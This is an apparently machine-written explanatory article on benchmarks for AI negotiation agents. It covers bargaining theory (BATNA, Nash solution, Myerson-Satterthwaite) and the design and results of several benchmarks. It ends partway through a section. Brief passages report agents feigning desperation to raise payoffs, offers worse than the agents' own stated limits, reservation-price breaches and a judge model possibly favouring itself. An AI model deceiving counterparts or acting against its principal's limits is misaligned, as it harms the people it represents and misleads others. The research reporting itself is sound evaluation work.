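# Benchmarks for negotiation and bargaining competence in AI systems

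## What does it mean to negotiate well?

Negotiation is a search for terms that two or more parties each prefer to no agreement. People have long delegated it to lawyers, brokers and purchasing managers, and have begun to delegate it to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can send messages, make phone calls and work through a task over many steps. A negotiation benchmark is a fixed set of bargaining exercises on which researchers score these agents. What the scores mean depends on what counts as bargaining well. Most of the vocabulary for describing good bargaining comes from economics and business schools, and predates AI agents by decades.

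*AI agents can save you money* (NEPM, 2026) describes how Bob Lindsey, a retired man in Houston, saved about $500 a year using Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026. Muse phoned companies to cancel one of his subscriptions and negotiate a lower price for another. It makes calls only for paying subscribers (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*). Harder bargaining still tends to involve people. In CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*, the founder of Wajo, whose agent negotiates healthcare costs and handles other chores, calls such systems "still very hybrid". Wajo keeps human assistants on call to finish a job.

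Whether $500 a year was a good result depends on how low the company would have gone, what Lindsey would have done if it had refused, and whether he gave up anything he cared about.

### The parts of a negotiation

Lindsey is the *principal*, the person or firm for whom an agent negotiates. The company on the telephone is the *counterpart*, the party on the other side. In a benchmark, the counterpart may be a human, another model or a simulator.

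A party's BATNA, or "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", is what it will do if the talks fail, and what it gets from that alternative is its *walk-away value*. The term comes from the handbook *Getting to Yes*, and *BATNAs in Negotiation* (Sebenius, 2016) corrects several common misreadings of it. A BATNA can be a negotiated deal with somebody else, or it can be to keep saying no to the same counterpart while delay improves the party's position. Every party has a BATNA, because a party that refuses a deal will do something next, however unpleasant.

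The walk-away value determines the *reservation value*, the worst price or terms a party can accept without being worse off than with no deal. Calculating the reservation value takes some work because the alternative rarely matches the proposed deal on every term. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *What is BATNA?* advises negotiators to translate the alternative into the terms of the current negotiation. Suppose a subscriber pays $50 a month, a rival offers the same service for $40, and switching costs $60 once. Over a year, leaving costs 12 × 40 + 60 = $540, or $45 a month. The subscriber should therefore accept $44 a month from the present company, although the rival's advertised price is lower.

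Reservation values are usually private, and a refusal does not reveal them. Lindsey asked a shop to match its own sale price on shirts he had already bought, and the shop said no. Muse then suggested wording for a one-time courtesy exception, and the shop refunded $54.11. The shop's first answer was what Sebenius calls a "tactical no" rather than a final one.

Benchmarks mostly take walk-away values as given. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which adapts exercises from a business school's negotiation courses, gives each side its walk-away value as a private number. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets the outside option to zero for both sides. Fixing these values makes scoring clean, but it leaves out the work of improving one's alternatives, which practitioners rate highly. Sebenius cites the merger lawyer Martin Lipton,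 who guessed that bringing in a rival bidder early is worth about 50 percent, and extra bargaining skill at the end 1 or 2 percent. Those are one lawyer's rough numbers, from company takeovers. Still, an agent that bargains very well from a poor alternative may serve its principal worse than a mediocre bargainer that first seeks competing offers.

The *zone of possible agreement* (ZOPA) is the set of deals that every party prefers to walking away, and it may be empty. A party's *surplus* is what a deal gives it above its walk-away value, and the *total pie* is the sum of all parties' surpluses.

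### Dividing a pie and enlarging it

If a seller will accept no less than 60 and a buyer will pay no more than 100, the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) runs from 60 to 100. If they settle at 85, the seller's surplus is 85 − 60 = 25 and the buyer's is 100 − 85 = 15, so the seller gets 25 of the 40 available, or 62.5%. Any other price in the range would change their shares but not the total surplus of 40. Dividing a fixed amount in this way is called *distributive* negotiation.

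When a negotiation covers more than one issue, the size of the pie, meaning the two sides' combined gain over their walk-away values, can depend on the deal they reach. Suppose an employer and a job candidate are settling a salary and a starting date. Each has 100 points to divide between the issues according to how much they matter. The candidate puts 80 on the salary and 20 on the date, and the employer does the reverse. Each has a walk-away value of 30 points. Meeting halfway on both issues gives each side 50 points (half of 80 plus half of 20). If the candidate instead gets the salary she wants and the employer gets the date it wants, each has 80 points. The trade increases the pie from 40 points to 100.

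| Deal | Candidate's points | Employer's points | Surpluses | Total pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both issues | 50 | 50 | 20 and 20 | 40 |
| Candidate wins on salary, employer on date | 80 | 80 | 50 and 50 | 100 |
| Candidate wins on salary and gets three-fifths of the date | 92 | 32 | 62 and 2 | 64 |
| Candidate wins on date, employer on salary | 20 | 20 | −10 and −10 | −20 |

This kind of bargaining, over several issues where trades can benefit both sides, is called *integrative*. Increasing the total value is *value creation*, and taking a larger share of it is *value claiming*. To find the good trade, a negotiator has to discover that the other side's priorities differ from its own. Two negotiators who assume their interests are opposed on every issue will probably meet in the middle, and may well leave pleased even though they missed 60 of the 100 available points.

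A deal is *Pareto-efficient* if no change to it can benefit one party without harming another. Meeting halfway fails this test, since both sides prefer the trade. In the price example, every price from 60 to 100 passes, so efficiency is of little use for judging haggling over one number. The third deal in the table also passes, even though it is lopsided and its pie is only 64, because no change can benefit the employer without harming the candidate. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, an early work on negotiating software, also distinguishes efficiency from the size of the pie. A deal that maximises the sum of benefits is always Pareto-efficient, but a Pareto-efficient deal may not maximise the sum. The paper gives the Pareto criterion priority because self-interested agents will not generally accept less for themselves to raise the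 sum.

That reasoning applies to the candidate's agent. If the parties move from the second deal to the third, the candidate gains 12 points and the employer loses 48. The agent should push for that move if it is scored only on the candidate's points, but not if it is scored on the two sides' combined points.

### The Nash bargaining solution

When many deals are efficient, *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) proposes that two reasonable parties should settle on the one that maximises the product of their surpluses. In the price example, the product at price *p* is (*p* − 60)(100 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 80, where each side gains 20 and the product is 400. At 85 it is 25 × 15 = 375. In the job example, meeting halfway gives 20 × 20 = 400 and the trade gives 50 × 50 = 2,500. No other deal has a larger product than the trade, because from there one side loses four points for each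 further point the other gains.

Nash did not simply assert the formula. He represented each party's preferences by a numerical utility, with zero for no deal and an arbitrary unit, allowed the parties to agree on lotteries between deals, and laid down three conditions on the solution:

- It must not be a deal that both parties could improve on.
- If some of the possible deals disappear but the solution remains available, it must remain the solution.
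- If the situation is symmetric between the parties, they must gain equally.

The proof starts by choosing units in which the deal with the largest product of gains is worth 1 to each side. No possible deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that deal and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So all the possible deals fit inside a symmetric square with (1, 1) on its edge. For that square, the first and third conditions select (1, 1). By the second condition, (1, 1) is still the answer after removing the deals in the square that were never available.

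The deal with the largest product of gains can have a smaller total than another deal, as Nash's own example of barter shows. Bill and Jack swap small possessions, and in the solution Bill gains 12 units and Jack 5, a sum of 17 and a product of 60. Bill gives Jack, among other things, a ball worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, a sum of 18 but a product of 56. The product rule thus selects a slightly smaller total that is divided more evenly. It also has the technical advantage that doubling all of one side's points does not change Nash's solution, though it can change which deal has the largest total. The total is therefore meaningful only if both sides' points are in a common unit, such as money.

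Nash's formula is better read as a reference point for AI agents than as a standard. It assumes that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled in bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. Negotiation tests deliberately violate the last two assumptions, because they measure differences in skill and usually hide each party's preferences from the other. If a seller gets 85, which is 5 more than the formula predicts, the difference may reflect the seller's skill or the buyer's hurry to reach a deal.

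Nash's bargaining solution is not the only defensible reference point. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to a unique solution, which differs from Nash's. Two sensible parties can therefore disagree about which deal is fair. This is one source of what researchers call normative disagreement, where parties fail to agree because they apply different standards of fairness.

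### Several meanings of "good"

Besides a large share and a large total pie, which conflicted in the job example, people may also want a high *deal rate*, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. The deal rate is easy to count, but also easy to raise by conceding. Zhang and colleagues split an agent's expected gain into the probability of a deal and the average gain when a deal is reached. An agent that closes every negotiation for a surplus of 10 gains 10 on average, while one that closes only six in ten, for a surplus of 25 each, gains 15. The second agent is better for a principal who can tolerate some failures, though somebody with one house to sell this month may reasonably prefer the first.

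When the ZOPA is empty, a high deal rate is a fault. A seller who needs 60 and faces a buyer who will pay at most 50 should leave, because any agreement makes at least one of them worse off. The last deal in the table hurts both. *Exit discipline* is the ability to walk away when no acceptable deal exists, and Zhang and colleagues score it separately, on episodes in which agreement is always a mistake. Sebenius quotes Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury Secretary, making the same point about human negotiators: "Sometimes you are better off not getting to yes." Knowing when to walk away is hard for an agent because it sees only its own reservation value and has to infer from offers and messages whether the counterpart is bluffing or really cannot move.

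The counterpart's satisfaction also matters if the parties will meet again. Researchers use the term *subjective value* for how the counterpart feels afterwards about the deal, the process and the relationship. A supplier who feels squeezed may deliver late or look for another customer, and a score based only on the terms of this contract won't reflect that. But satisfaction alone is a poor measure of an agent, because an agent can easily please the counterpart by giving away its principal's money.

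The last part of negotiating well is fidelity to the principal's interests and instructions. A principal may forbid certain terms, and Zhu and colleagues model these deal-breakers as having a utility of minus infinity, so that no concession elsewhere can make up for them. Other instructions concern conduct, such as what the agent may disclose or promise. An agent can win excellent terms by breaking these instructions, so Zhu and colleagues report deception, compliance with instructions and reputation alongside the payoffs.

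An agent's loyalty to its principal can conflict with kindness to others. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports on an experiment in which agents chose books for people. Agents told to make sure everyone got a book accepted a lower-ranked one twice as often. They negotiated worse only if that instruction didn't reflect their principal's wishes, for example if he cared more about getting his favourite book than about the group doing well. Loupia also reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been consulting law firms about how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. Agents don't yet have professional rules for this conflict, as lawyers do, and rely mainly on their instructions.

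Ranking agents on all of these with a single score requires deciding how much weight to give each one. The right weights differ between a one-off sale and a long supply contract.

### Why some worthwhile deals must fail

Not every missed deal inside the ZOPA is an error. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) considers one seller and one buyer, each of whom knows what the object is worth to themselves but has only a probability distribution for what it is worth to the other. The paper proves that if the two ranges of possible values overlap, no bargaining rules can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more, as long as both sides pursue their own interest, neither expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider pays a subsidy.

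Each side gains by misstating the price it would accept. A seller who would take 60 has reason to demand more, because he gets a better price in every deal that still goes through, though he sometimes loses a buyer who would have paid 62. To make honesty worthwhile, the rules would have to reward both sides for it, and the two rewards together would exceed the value the trade produces.

Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a case where both values are equally likely to lie anywhere in the same range, say from 0 to 100. Under the best possible rules, the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. In one simple game that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two prices; otherwise they don't trade. In equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy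 alone, a seller whose value is 60 names 65. A buyer whose value is 100 names 75, and they trade at 70. A buyer whose value is 80 names about 62, so there is no deal, even though a trade would have produced a surplus of 20 and neither party has made a mistake.

In this case, seven in sixteen of the worthwhile trades fail (about 44%), but they carry only 5/32 of the possible gains (about 16%) because they are the trades with the least at stake. For all of them to go through, an outsider would have to pay in a sixth of the range, about 17, at every encounter, which equals the average gain from perfect trading.

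Myerson and Satterthwaite's result fails for some situations with only a few possible values. For example, if the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, all equally likely, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade. The result also assumes that the value of money to each party is constant. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, showed that efficient trade can be possible without that assumption. A later version of the paper surveys other ways to avoid or reduce the inefficiency, including markets with many buyers and sellers, where it shrinks as their numbers grow. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that private information prevents at most half of the possible gains from trade when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

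When two agents bargain over a single price and neither knows the other's limit, the situation is close to the original setting, so even flawless, self-interested bargainers would not reach a 100% deal rate. A pair that does may have happened to get favorable cases, or one agent may be revealing its reservation value, which reliably closes deals but leaves its principal with little of the surplus.

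## How is a negotiation benchmark built?

A negotiation benchmark consists of a scenario, private payoffs for each side, rules about who speaks and when the talk ends, a way to determine what the parties agreed to, and a score. Any of these choices can change which model ranks highest. Researchers worked on several of these components long before language models could negotiate, and newer benchmarks still reuse material from that earlier work.

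### From bidding software to conversation

In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, an annual contest that began in 2010, programs negotiate with each other over several issues at once. The organisers give each program a formula that assigns points to every possible contract, and the programs exchange complete contracts rather than sentences. Each offer is therefore unambiguous, and its points can be calculated directly. But the format excludes questions, arguments and bluffs, which make up much of human bargaining.

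Some negotiation benchmarks are built from collections of human dialogue. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis et al., 2017), pairs of people chatted to divide a set of books, hats and balls. Each person had private point values for the items, and afterwards each separately recorded who was to get what. If the two records conflicted, both scored zero. In CraigslistBargain (He et al., 2018), a buyer with a private target price haggles over a real second-hand listing. In *CaSiNo* (Chawla et al., 2021), people played campsite neighbours who split packages of food, water and firewood. Players also reported how satisfied they were and how much they liked the other person, so the dataset includes a measure of subjective value.

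A model can learn from recorded conversations, but a recording can't respond to a new offer. Testing a model's bargaining requires a live counterpart, and the cheapest one is another model. Bianchi and colleagues (2024) took this route in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, which introduced a platform called NegotiationArena with three types of game:

- In the resource exchange game, each player holds a stock of goods and the two try to arrange a trade.
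- In the multi-turn ultimatum game, the players make proposals for splitting a sum of money, and get nothing if they never agree.
- In the buying and selling game, a seller with a production cost bargains with a buyer who has a maximum price.

Agents that pretended to be desperate raised their payoffs by about 20% against GPT-4, which a test without conversation could not have detected.

### The scenario and the payoffs

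Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, published their prompts, payoff tables and the side experiments behind their settings, so the design choices in their game are unusually easy to see. One agent represents a landlord and the other a prospective tenant, and they negotiate a rent from $500 to $1,500 in steps of $100. The landlord's agent gets 0 points at $500 and 10 at $1,500, the tenant's agent gets the reverse, and neither sees the other's table. Researchers call an exercise with private points for every possible term a *scoreable game*. Business schools have long taught with such games, and PieArena and several tests with more than two parties use them too.

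Davidson and colleagues made the game harder in steps. The simplest version has one issue on which the two sides are opposed, such as the rent. Another has one issue on which both sides want the same thing, a 36-month lease, but have to discover that they agree. Harder versions combine two issues, and the hardest are integrative, meaning that the two sides have different priorities.

For opposed issues, the designer can calculate the largest possible combined payoff beforehand. If the sides put weights *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ on issue *i*, and each side's weights add up to 1, this payoff is the sum over all issues of max(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ). The pair reaches it by giving each issue to whichever side cares more about it. With identical priorities the sum is 1, so an even split gives each side 0.5. With the opposite 80/20 weights of the earlier job example, the sum is 1.6, or 0.8 each. There is no equally simple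 reference score when the game mixes opposed and shared interests with unequal weights, because it is unclear which efficient deal should count as the best.

The wording of a scenario can unintentionally favour one side. Mentioning an employer or a particular country may bring assumptions about power or manners into the negotiation. Davidson and colleagues therefore had each model play both roles and take both starting positions, and averaged the results.

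The rental game cannot measure exit discipline, because no complete deal is ever worse than walking away. No entry in its payoff tables is worth less than zero, and failing to agree is worth exactly zero. An agent that accepted every offer would get poor terms but would never breach its principal's limit.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that deliberately includes negotiations that should end without a deal. A buyer and a seller bargain over one item from a catalogue of 2,332 products, 1,402 of them from CraigslistBargain. A program picks each side's reservation price at random. The seller's is between 60% and 90% of the item's lowest historical price, and the buyer's is between 40% of that low and slightly more than the historical high. In about 35% of cases, the buyer's reservation price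 is below the seller's, so no price is acceptable to both.

Fresh random numbers prevent a model from memorising the answers, but the rule that generates them still leaves a pattern. Both agents can look up the historical prices. If the historical low was $100, the seller's limit is always between $60 and $90, so an offer of $90 is always high enough. An agent trained for long enough in this environment could learn this pattern and appear to be good at judging sellers.

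### Who speaks, and for how long

On each turn of the rental game, an agent writes a private note and then a public message, each of at most 64 words. The note, which must list the terms the agent would currently accept, gives the model room to think and lets researchers compare those terms with its offers. When gpt-4 and gpt-3.5 played against copies of themselves in 2023, 91% of their offers were consistent with the preceding note. The figure was 79% for claude-2 and Google's chat-bison, so about one offer in five was worse for the principal than the terms the agent had just called acceptable.

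Small decisions about format affected the results. Switching from a written transcript to a direct dialogue raised gpt-3.5's agreement rate from 44% to 49%. Davidson and colleagues still used the transcript because some companies' interfaces could not support the dialogue.

Showing agents the round number raised gpt-4's agreement rate by almost 50% but made little difference to gpt-3.5. Without it, two copies of gpt-4 would get close quickly, say to $900 against $1,000, and then creep towards the middle through $925 and $942 until the ten rounds ran out. A comparison of the two models thus partly depends on whether they can see the round number. Small concessions are also quite sensible for an agent that doesn't know when the talks will end. A visible deadline has a drawback too, since whoever speaks last can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

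The opening offer also affects the final price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) varied it in a simulated camera sale. Buyers running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, paid an average of $444.60 when the seller opened at $550, $432.10 when the seller opened at $520, and $422.60 when the buyer named the first price. Buyers running on the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $485.60 when they went first, slightly more than in either of the other conditions.

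In Bergemann and colleagues' benchmark, the seller always posts the first price, and sellers take most of the surplus in nearly every pairing. When OpenAI's o3 bargained with a copy of itself, the seller took 67.7% of the surplus, but two copies of DeepSeek-V3 split it almost evenly. Testing each model in both roles keeps the seller's advantage from distorting the overall ranking, but the two roles need separate scores to show how an agent will perform for a principal who only buys.

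### What ends the talk, and what the parties agreed

A rental negotiation ends after ten rounds, or earlier if both agents write "We agree on all issues." The phrase proved unreliable as a sign of agreement, because agents can both write it while their private notes list different rents, or settle every issue without writing it. Davidson and colleagues therefore counted two kinds of agreement. In a *soft* agreement, both agents' private notes list the same acceptable terms. A *hard* agreement also requires both agents to write the phrase. If they write the phrase but their notes don't match, the negotiation counts as no deal.

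Claude-2, playing against itself, reached soft agreement in 61% of games but hard agreement in only 26%. For gpt-3.5 the figures were 46% and 40%. Claude-2 therefore ranks first on soft agreement and gpt-3.5 on hard agreement. Neither measure is quite what a principal would want. The hard measure penalises a model for omitting a set phrase that no landlord would insist on. The soft measure can count a deal when both sides would privately accept $900 but neither has told the other, which would leave a real tenant without a flat.

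Davidson and colleagues considered reading the deal from the messages but judged this too error-prone at the time, because people and models express the same term in many ways. For example, "no subletting" means the same as "0 days of subletting". To read the notes, they used fixed text patterns where possible and gpt-3.5 where the patterns failed. Any mistake by the reading model then looks like a mistake by the negotiator. Newer models read far better and avoid most of these mistakes, but they cannot settle what a message means when the message itself is ambiguous. A sentence such as "similar flats go for $900" may be an offer, a hint or a remark about the market, and its writer may prefer to leave that open.

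Bergemann and colleagues separate binding offers from talk. Their agents can send any message, but only a special command creates an offer, and only another command accepts or rejects it. Other commands look up historical prices, wait for a reply or end the negotiation without a deal. Each agent can use up to three commands in a turn, and the talks last at most ten rounds. Because offers and responses are commands, software can calculate both sides' surpluses, the speed of each side's concessions and every breach of a reservation price without a person or model interpreting the messages.

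This precision leaves some negotiation skills untested. An agent that telephones a landlord has to notice when a vague remark is an offer and avoid committing its principal by accident. The payoffs also ignore everything except the price. The command for making an offer has a field for extras, and the instructions encourage agents to explore bonuses and bundles, but the buyer's payoff is the reservation price minus the price paid. A buyer that talks the seller into free delivery gets no credit for it, and a seller loses nothing by lying about the condition of the goods.

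### What the rental game found in 2023

Davidson and colleagues first checked whether each model could reach at least one agreement in ten attempts at the single-issue game. Meta's LLaMA 2 models failed because they lost track of their roles and did not follow the instructions. The table gives results for the five models that also negotiated with each other. These results are from *mirror-play*, where a model negotiates with a copy of itself.

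| Model (2023) | Soft agreement, all games | Hard agreement, all games | Soft agreement, one opposed issue | Soft agreement, one shared interest | Payoff when agreed, one shared interest (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-2 | 61% | 26% | 88% | 75% | 0.61 |
| gpt-3.5 | 46% | 40% | 53% | 69% | 0.78 |
| command (Cohere) | 36% | 18% | 10% | 60% | 0.78 |
| gpt-4 | 28% | 19% | 75% | 58% | 0.99 |
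| chat-bison (Google) | 19% | 10% | 35% | 46% | 0.92 |

When the two sides wanted the same thing, claude-2 closed more deals than gpt-4 but often missed the lease that suited both. With failed negotiations scored as zero, gpt-4 averaged 0.57 and claude-2 averaged 0.46, so ranking them by deal rate alone would have wrongly put claude-2 first.

All five models did poorly at trading across issues. In games with two opposed issues and different priorities, the models averaged between 0.52 and 0.56 when they reached agreement, hardly better than the 0.5 available without any trade. GPT-4 reached agreement in only 5% of these games.

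Mirror-play cannot measure how well a model claims value, because when two copies of a model divide a fixed amount, their average payoff is half of it, however well or badly they bargain. Measuring value claiming requires *cross-play*, in which different models negotiate with each other. In cross-play, gpt-3.5 led in most categories. In purely competitive games that ended in agreement, it took 57% of the payoff against gpt-4, which was the more capable model by most other measures. Claude-2's soft agreement rate fell from 61% against itself to 50% against other models, so part of its success in mirror-play came from facing a model that agreed more readily. The differences are often within the margin of error, however, because each model had only about 25 runs in each setting, and gpt-4 had about 15.

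Private information doesn't seem to explain many of these failures. When Davidson and colleagues showed gpt-3.5 the other side's payoffs, its agreement rate barely changed, from 40% to 42.5%. The agents were mostly failing at the conversation itself. Later models have largely overcome this problem. The five 2025 models that Bergemann and colleagues tested closed between 86% and 98% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible, though their game is easier in one respect because it has a single issue. Deal rates this high barely distinguish one model from another.

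### Scoring surplus from binding offers

The binding-offer benchmark scores each agent on three main measures: how often it accepts a price beyond its limit, what share of the surplus it gets when a valid deal is reached, and how often its negotiations end in agreement. An agent's *surplus efficiency* is the share of the available surplus it obtains when failed deals count as zero, which is approximately the second measure multiplied by the third. Bergemann and colleagues had each of the five models play buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 items, for 15,000 negotiations in total.

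O3 obtained the largest share of the available surplus in both roles, 46.3% as a buyer and 73.6% as a seller, and also had the highest deal rate in both. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, but it then conceded fast enough to close deals. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it obtained only 21.0% of the surplus in that role and also closed the fewest deals. Its share rose from 17% on the items for which its limit was lowest to 30% on those for which it was highest. There was usually more room for error on the latter, so a benchmark that used only expensive goods would have given it a higher score.

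When a deal was possible, every model breached its reservation price less than 1% of the time. When no deal was possible, no model averaged more than 2.3% as a seller, but against o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. An agent's ability to respect its limit therefore depends on its counterpart, and a test with a mild counterpart can overstate that ability. Agents might also do worse without the instructions used here, which required them to calculate their payoff before deciding and included expert advice on tactics.

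The choice of score matters even more when the score is used to train a model. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but lowered their deal rate. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outcomes, with GPT-4.1 as the counterpart. The deal rate recovered, but the models lost some of their gain in surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance, and they propose an explicit penalty for breaching the limit.

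### Asking a judge model

Many negotiations have no table of points for scoring the outcome. A designer can instead show the transcript to a judge model and ask for a rating, such as 1 to 5. The judge can detect that an agent contradicted itself, ignored a question or insulted the other side, which a formula based on the price misses. It is much less reliable at assessing whether the deal was good, because that depends on the reservation values, which do not appear in the messages. It may also give a higher rating to an agent that overpays but writes well than to one that gets a bargain but writes clumsily.

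In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) reran several agent benchmarks with a common harness, the software that prompts a model and carries out its actions. One was the bargaining task from MultiAgentBench, a 2025 collection of tests for groups of agents. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 72.1 out of 100 to 38.4, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 74.5 to 57.7, widening the gap between them from 2.4 points to 19.3. Zhu and colleagues attribute Llama's fall to the replacement of the original prompts, coordination and command formats. The judge must have changed too, because they used Gemini 3 Flash, which did not exist when the original scores came out. The rerun cannot show how much of the difference comes from the judge.

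Gemini 3 Flash, which was also the judge, had the highest bargaining score among the newer models at 91.0, compared with 79.4 for GPT-5 mini and 79.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Its score may reflect better bargaining, but a judge can also favour its own style of writing. Using a second judge from another company would be the obvious way to check for this.

### Fitting a score to human preferences

MERIT, the measure that Oh and colleagues propose, starts from the observation that people care about more than money. It applies only to buyers, and adds up three parts:

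MERIT = 1.0139 × CS + 0.8812 × NP + 1.1049 × AR

Consumer surplus (CS) is the buyer's maximum minus the price paid, divided by the buyer's maximum minus the seller's cost. Negotiation power (NP) is the seller's first price minus the price paid, divided by the first price minus the seller's cost. The acquisition ratio (AR) measures how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted, by comparing numerical representations of the two product descriptions. The three scores add up to at most 3, and a failed negotiation scores 0.

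The weights come from a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents read pairs of negotiations and chose the better one from the buyer's point of view. The survey collected 180 responses, 20 for each of nine products, before Oh and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks. MERIT predicted respondents' choices with an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.68 for profit alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

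Most of that improvement probably comes from choices between different products. For one product, with the cost and the first price fixed, CS and NP both fall as the price rises, so MERIT and profit always rank deals in the same order. Unlike profit, MERIT can detect when a buyer gets a good price on the wrong camera. But it measures this mismatch crudely. A buyer who wants premium wine and buys sparkling wine still gets an AR of 0.56, the lowest value for any item in the benchmark.

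The treatment of failed deals is a bigger problem. Suppose a camera costs the seller $400, the first price is $550 and the buyer will pay at most $500. Buying the desired camera for $450 gives CS = 50/100 and NP = 100/150, for a MERIT score of 2.20. Paying the full $500 leaves the buyer no better off than walking away, yet it scores 1.40, because AR is still 1 and the price has come down by $50. An agent that always pays $500 therefore gains nothing for the buyer but still outscores an agent that makes a deal at $450 in six negotiations out of ten and fails in the other four, for an average of 1.32.

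The survey does not show whether people would agree with that ranking. Its pairs varied the price or the product, and Oh and colleagues borrow from economics the assumption that a failed deal scores zero. The respondents were also onlookers who were not spending their own money.

Like any score based on the outcome, MERIT also misses odd conduct during the negotiation. In one dialogue, a buyer running on GPT-4o mini offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and finally returned to $480 and agreed. These reductions are obvious in a log of binding offers but can't be seen in the final price.

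Oh and colleagues also put the MERIT formula into the agents' instructions. The average score of six newer models buying single items from DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 1.58 to 1.75, and GPT-5.1's score rose from 1.85 to 2.03. Agents that know how they will be scored can be expected to score higher, so the researchers also compared deal rates, prices and profits, and report that these support the same conclusion.

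## How can a test show why an agent negotiates badly?

When two language models bargain, the price depends on both of them, so a bad result for one side has several possible explanations. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models negotiate supply contracts with each other. When Alibaba's Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer took 91.4% of the surplus. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max took 61.2% as the buyer and 21.0% as the seller, which suggests that much of the 91.4% came from weak selling by the other copy.

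Changing partners can show which role is weak, but not why. A seller may get a low price because it misjudged what the buyer would pay, because it judged correctly but conceded too fast, or because it took a friendly message as a reason to be generous. Each fault needs a different fix. Rankings from many live opponents have the same limitation, since researchers cannot see which other offers the opposing model would have accepted.

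### A counterpart made of formulas

In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues replace the opposing model with a program whose rules they know completely. The tested agent bargains over one price for at most ten rounds. Before bargaining starts, the program draws three hidden facts about the counterpart: its reservation value, its urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, and its stance, which is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. The agent has to infer these facts from prices and messages alone.

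A typical round has four steps:

1. The agent makes an offer, accepts the counterpart's last offer or leaves.
2. If the agent made an offer, the program decides whether to accept it. It never accepts a price beyond the counterpart's limit. Within the limit, acceptance is more likely if the price is good, the counterpart is urgent or the deadline is near.
3. If the program does not accept, it may walk away, but only after a grace period and only if the agent's offer is beyond its limit.
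4. Otherwise it makes a new offer, moving part of the way from its last price towards its limit.

If the counterpart's last price was *p*, its reservation value is *r* and it moves by a fraction λ, its next price is

*p* − λ(*p* − *r*)

plus some random noise. Suppose a seller has a limit of 60, last asked for 100 and moves by a quarter of the distance each time. It will ask for 90 next, and 82.50 after that. Urgent and conciliatory counterparts move by a larger fraction. The fraction shrinks when the agent has just conceded a lot, so an agent that gives ground quickly gets less in return.

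The program chooses a decision, a price and a tone, and GPT-5.2 then writes the message. The wording cannot change the price. Every tested agent faces the same 1,800 negotiations, with the same hidden facts and random draws, so differences in the results come from what the agents did.

### Six families and three regimes

The program has six sets of parameters, which Zhang and colleagues call families. The agent doesn't know which family it is facing.

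| Family | What drives its prices | What its messages reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | Mostly its hidden facts | Its real stance |
| Taciturn | Mostly its hidden facts | Nothing; the tone is always neutral |
| Expressive | Largely the agent's recent moves | Its real stance |
| Strategic | Largely the agent's recent moves | Nothing; the tone is always neutral |
| Stochastic | A mixture of both, with much random noise | Little; the tone is unreliable |
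| Adversarial | Hardball tactics, usually with an aggressive stance | Nothing; the tone is always negative and pressing |

Comparing an agent's results across families of counterparts isolates particular skills. For example, Candid and Taciturn counterparts set their prices by the same rules, so if an agent gets a different surplus from them, the difference comes from how it reacts to their messages.

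Each family appears in three regimes with 100 negotiations apiece. In the *overlap* regime, a deal is possible and the agent has to get a good share of the surplus. The *urgency-shift* regime puts the counterpart under more time pressure without changing the value of any deal, so an agent that notices the pressure can profit by holding out. In the *no-deal* regime, the buyer's limit is below the seller's, which tests whether the agent walks away. No-deal cases are hardest when the two limits nearly meet, because they look much like negotiations with a narrow range of acceptable prices.

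Within each family and regime, the agent buys in half of the negotiations and sells in the other half, and it goes first in half of each.

### Splitting the score

The main score is surplus efficiency, calculated only on the 1,200 negotiations where a deal is possible. Because failed deals count as zero, it splits exactly into two factors:

surplus efficiency = deal rate × surplus per deal

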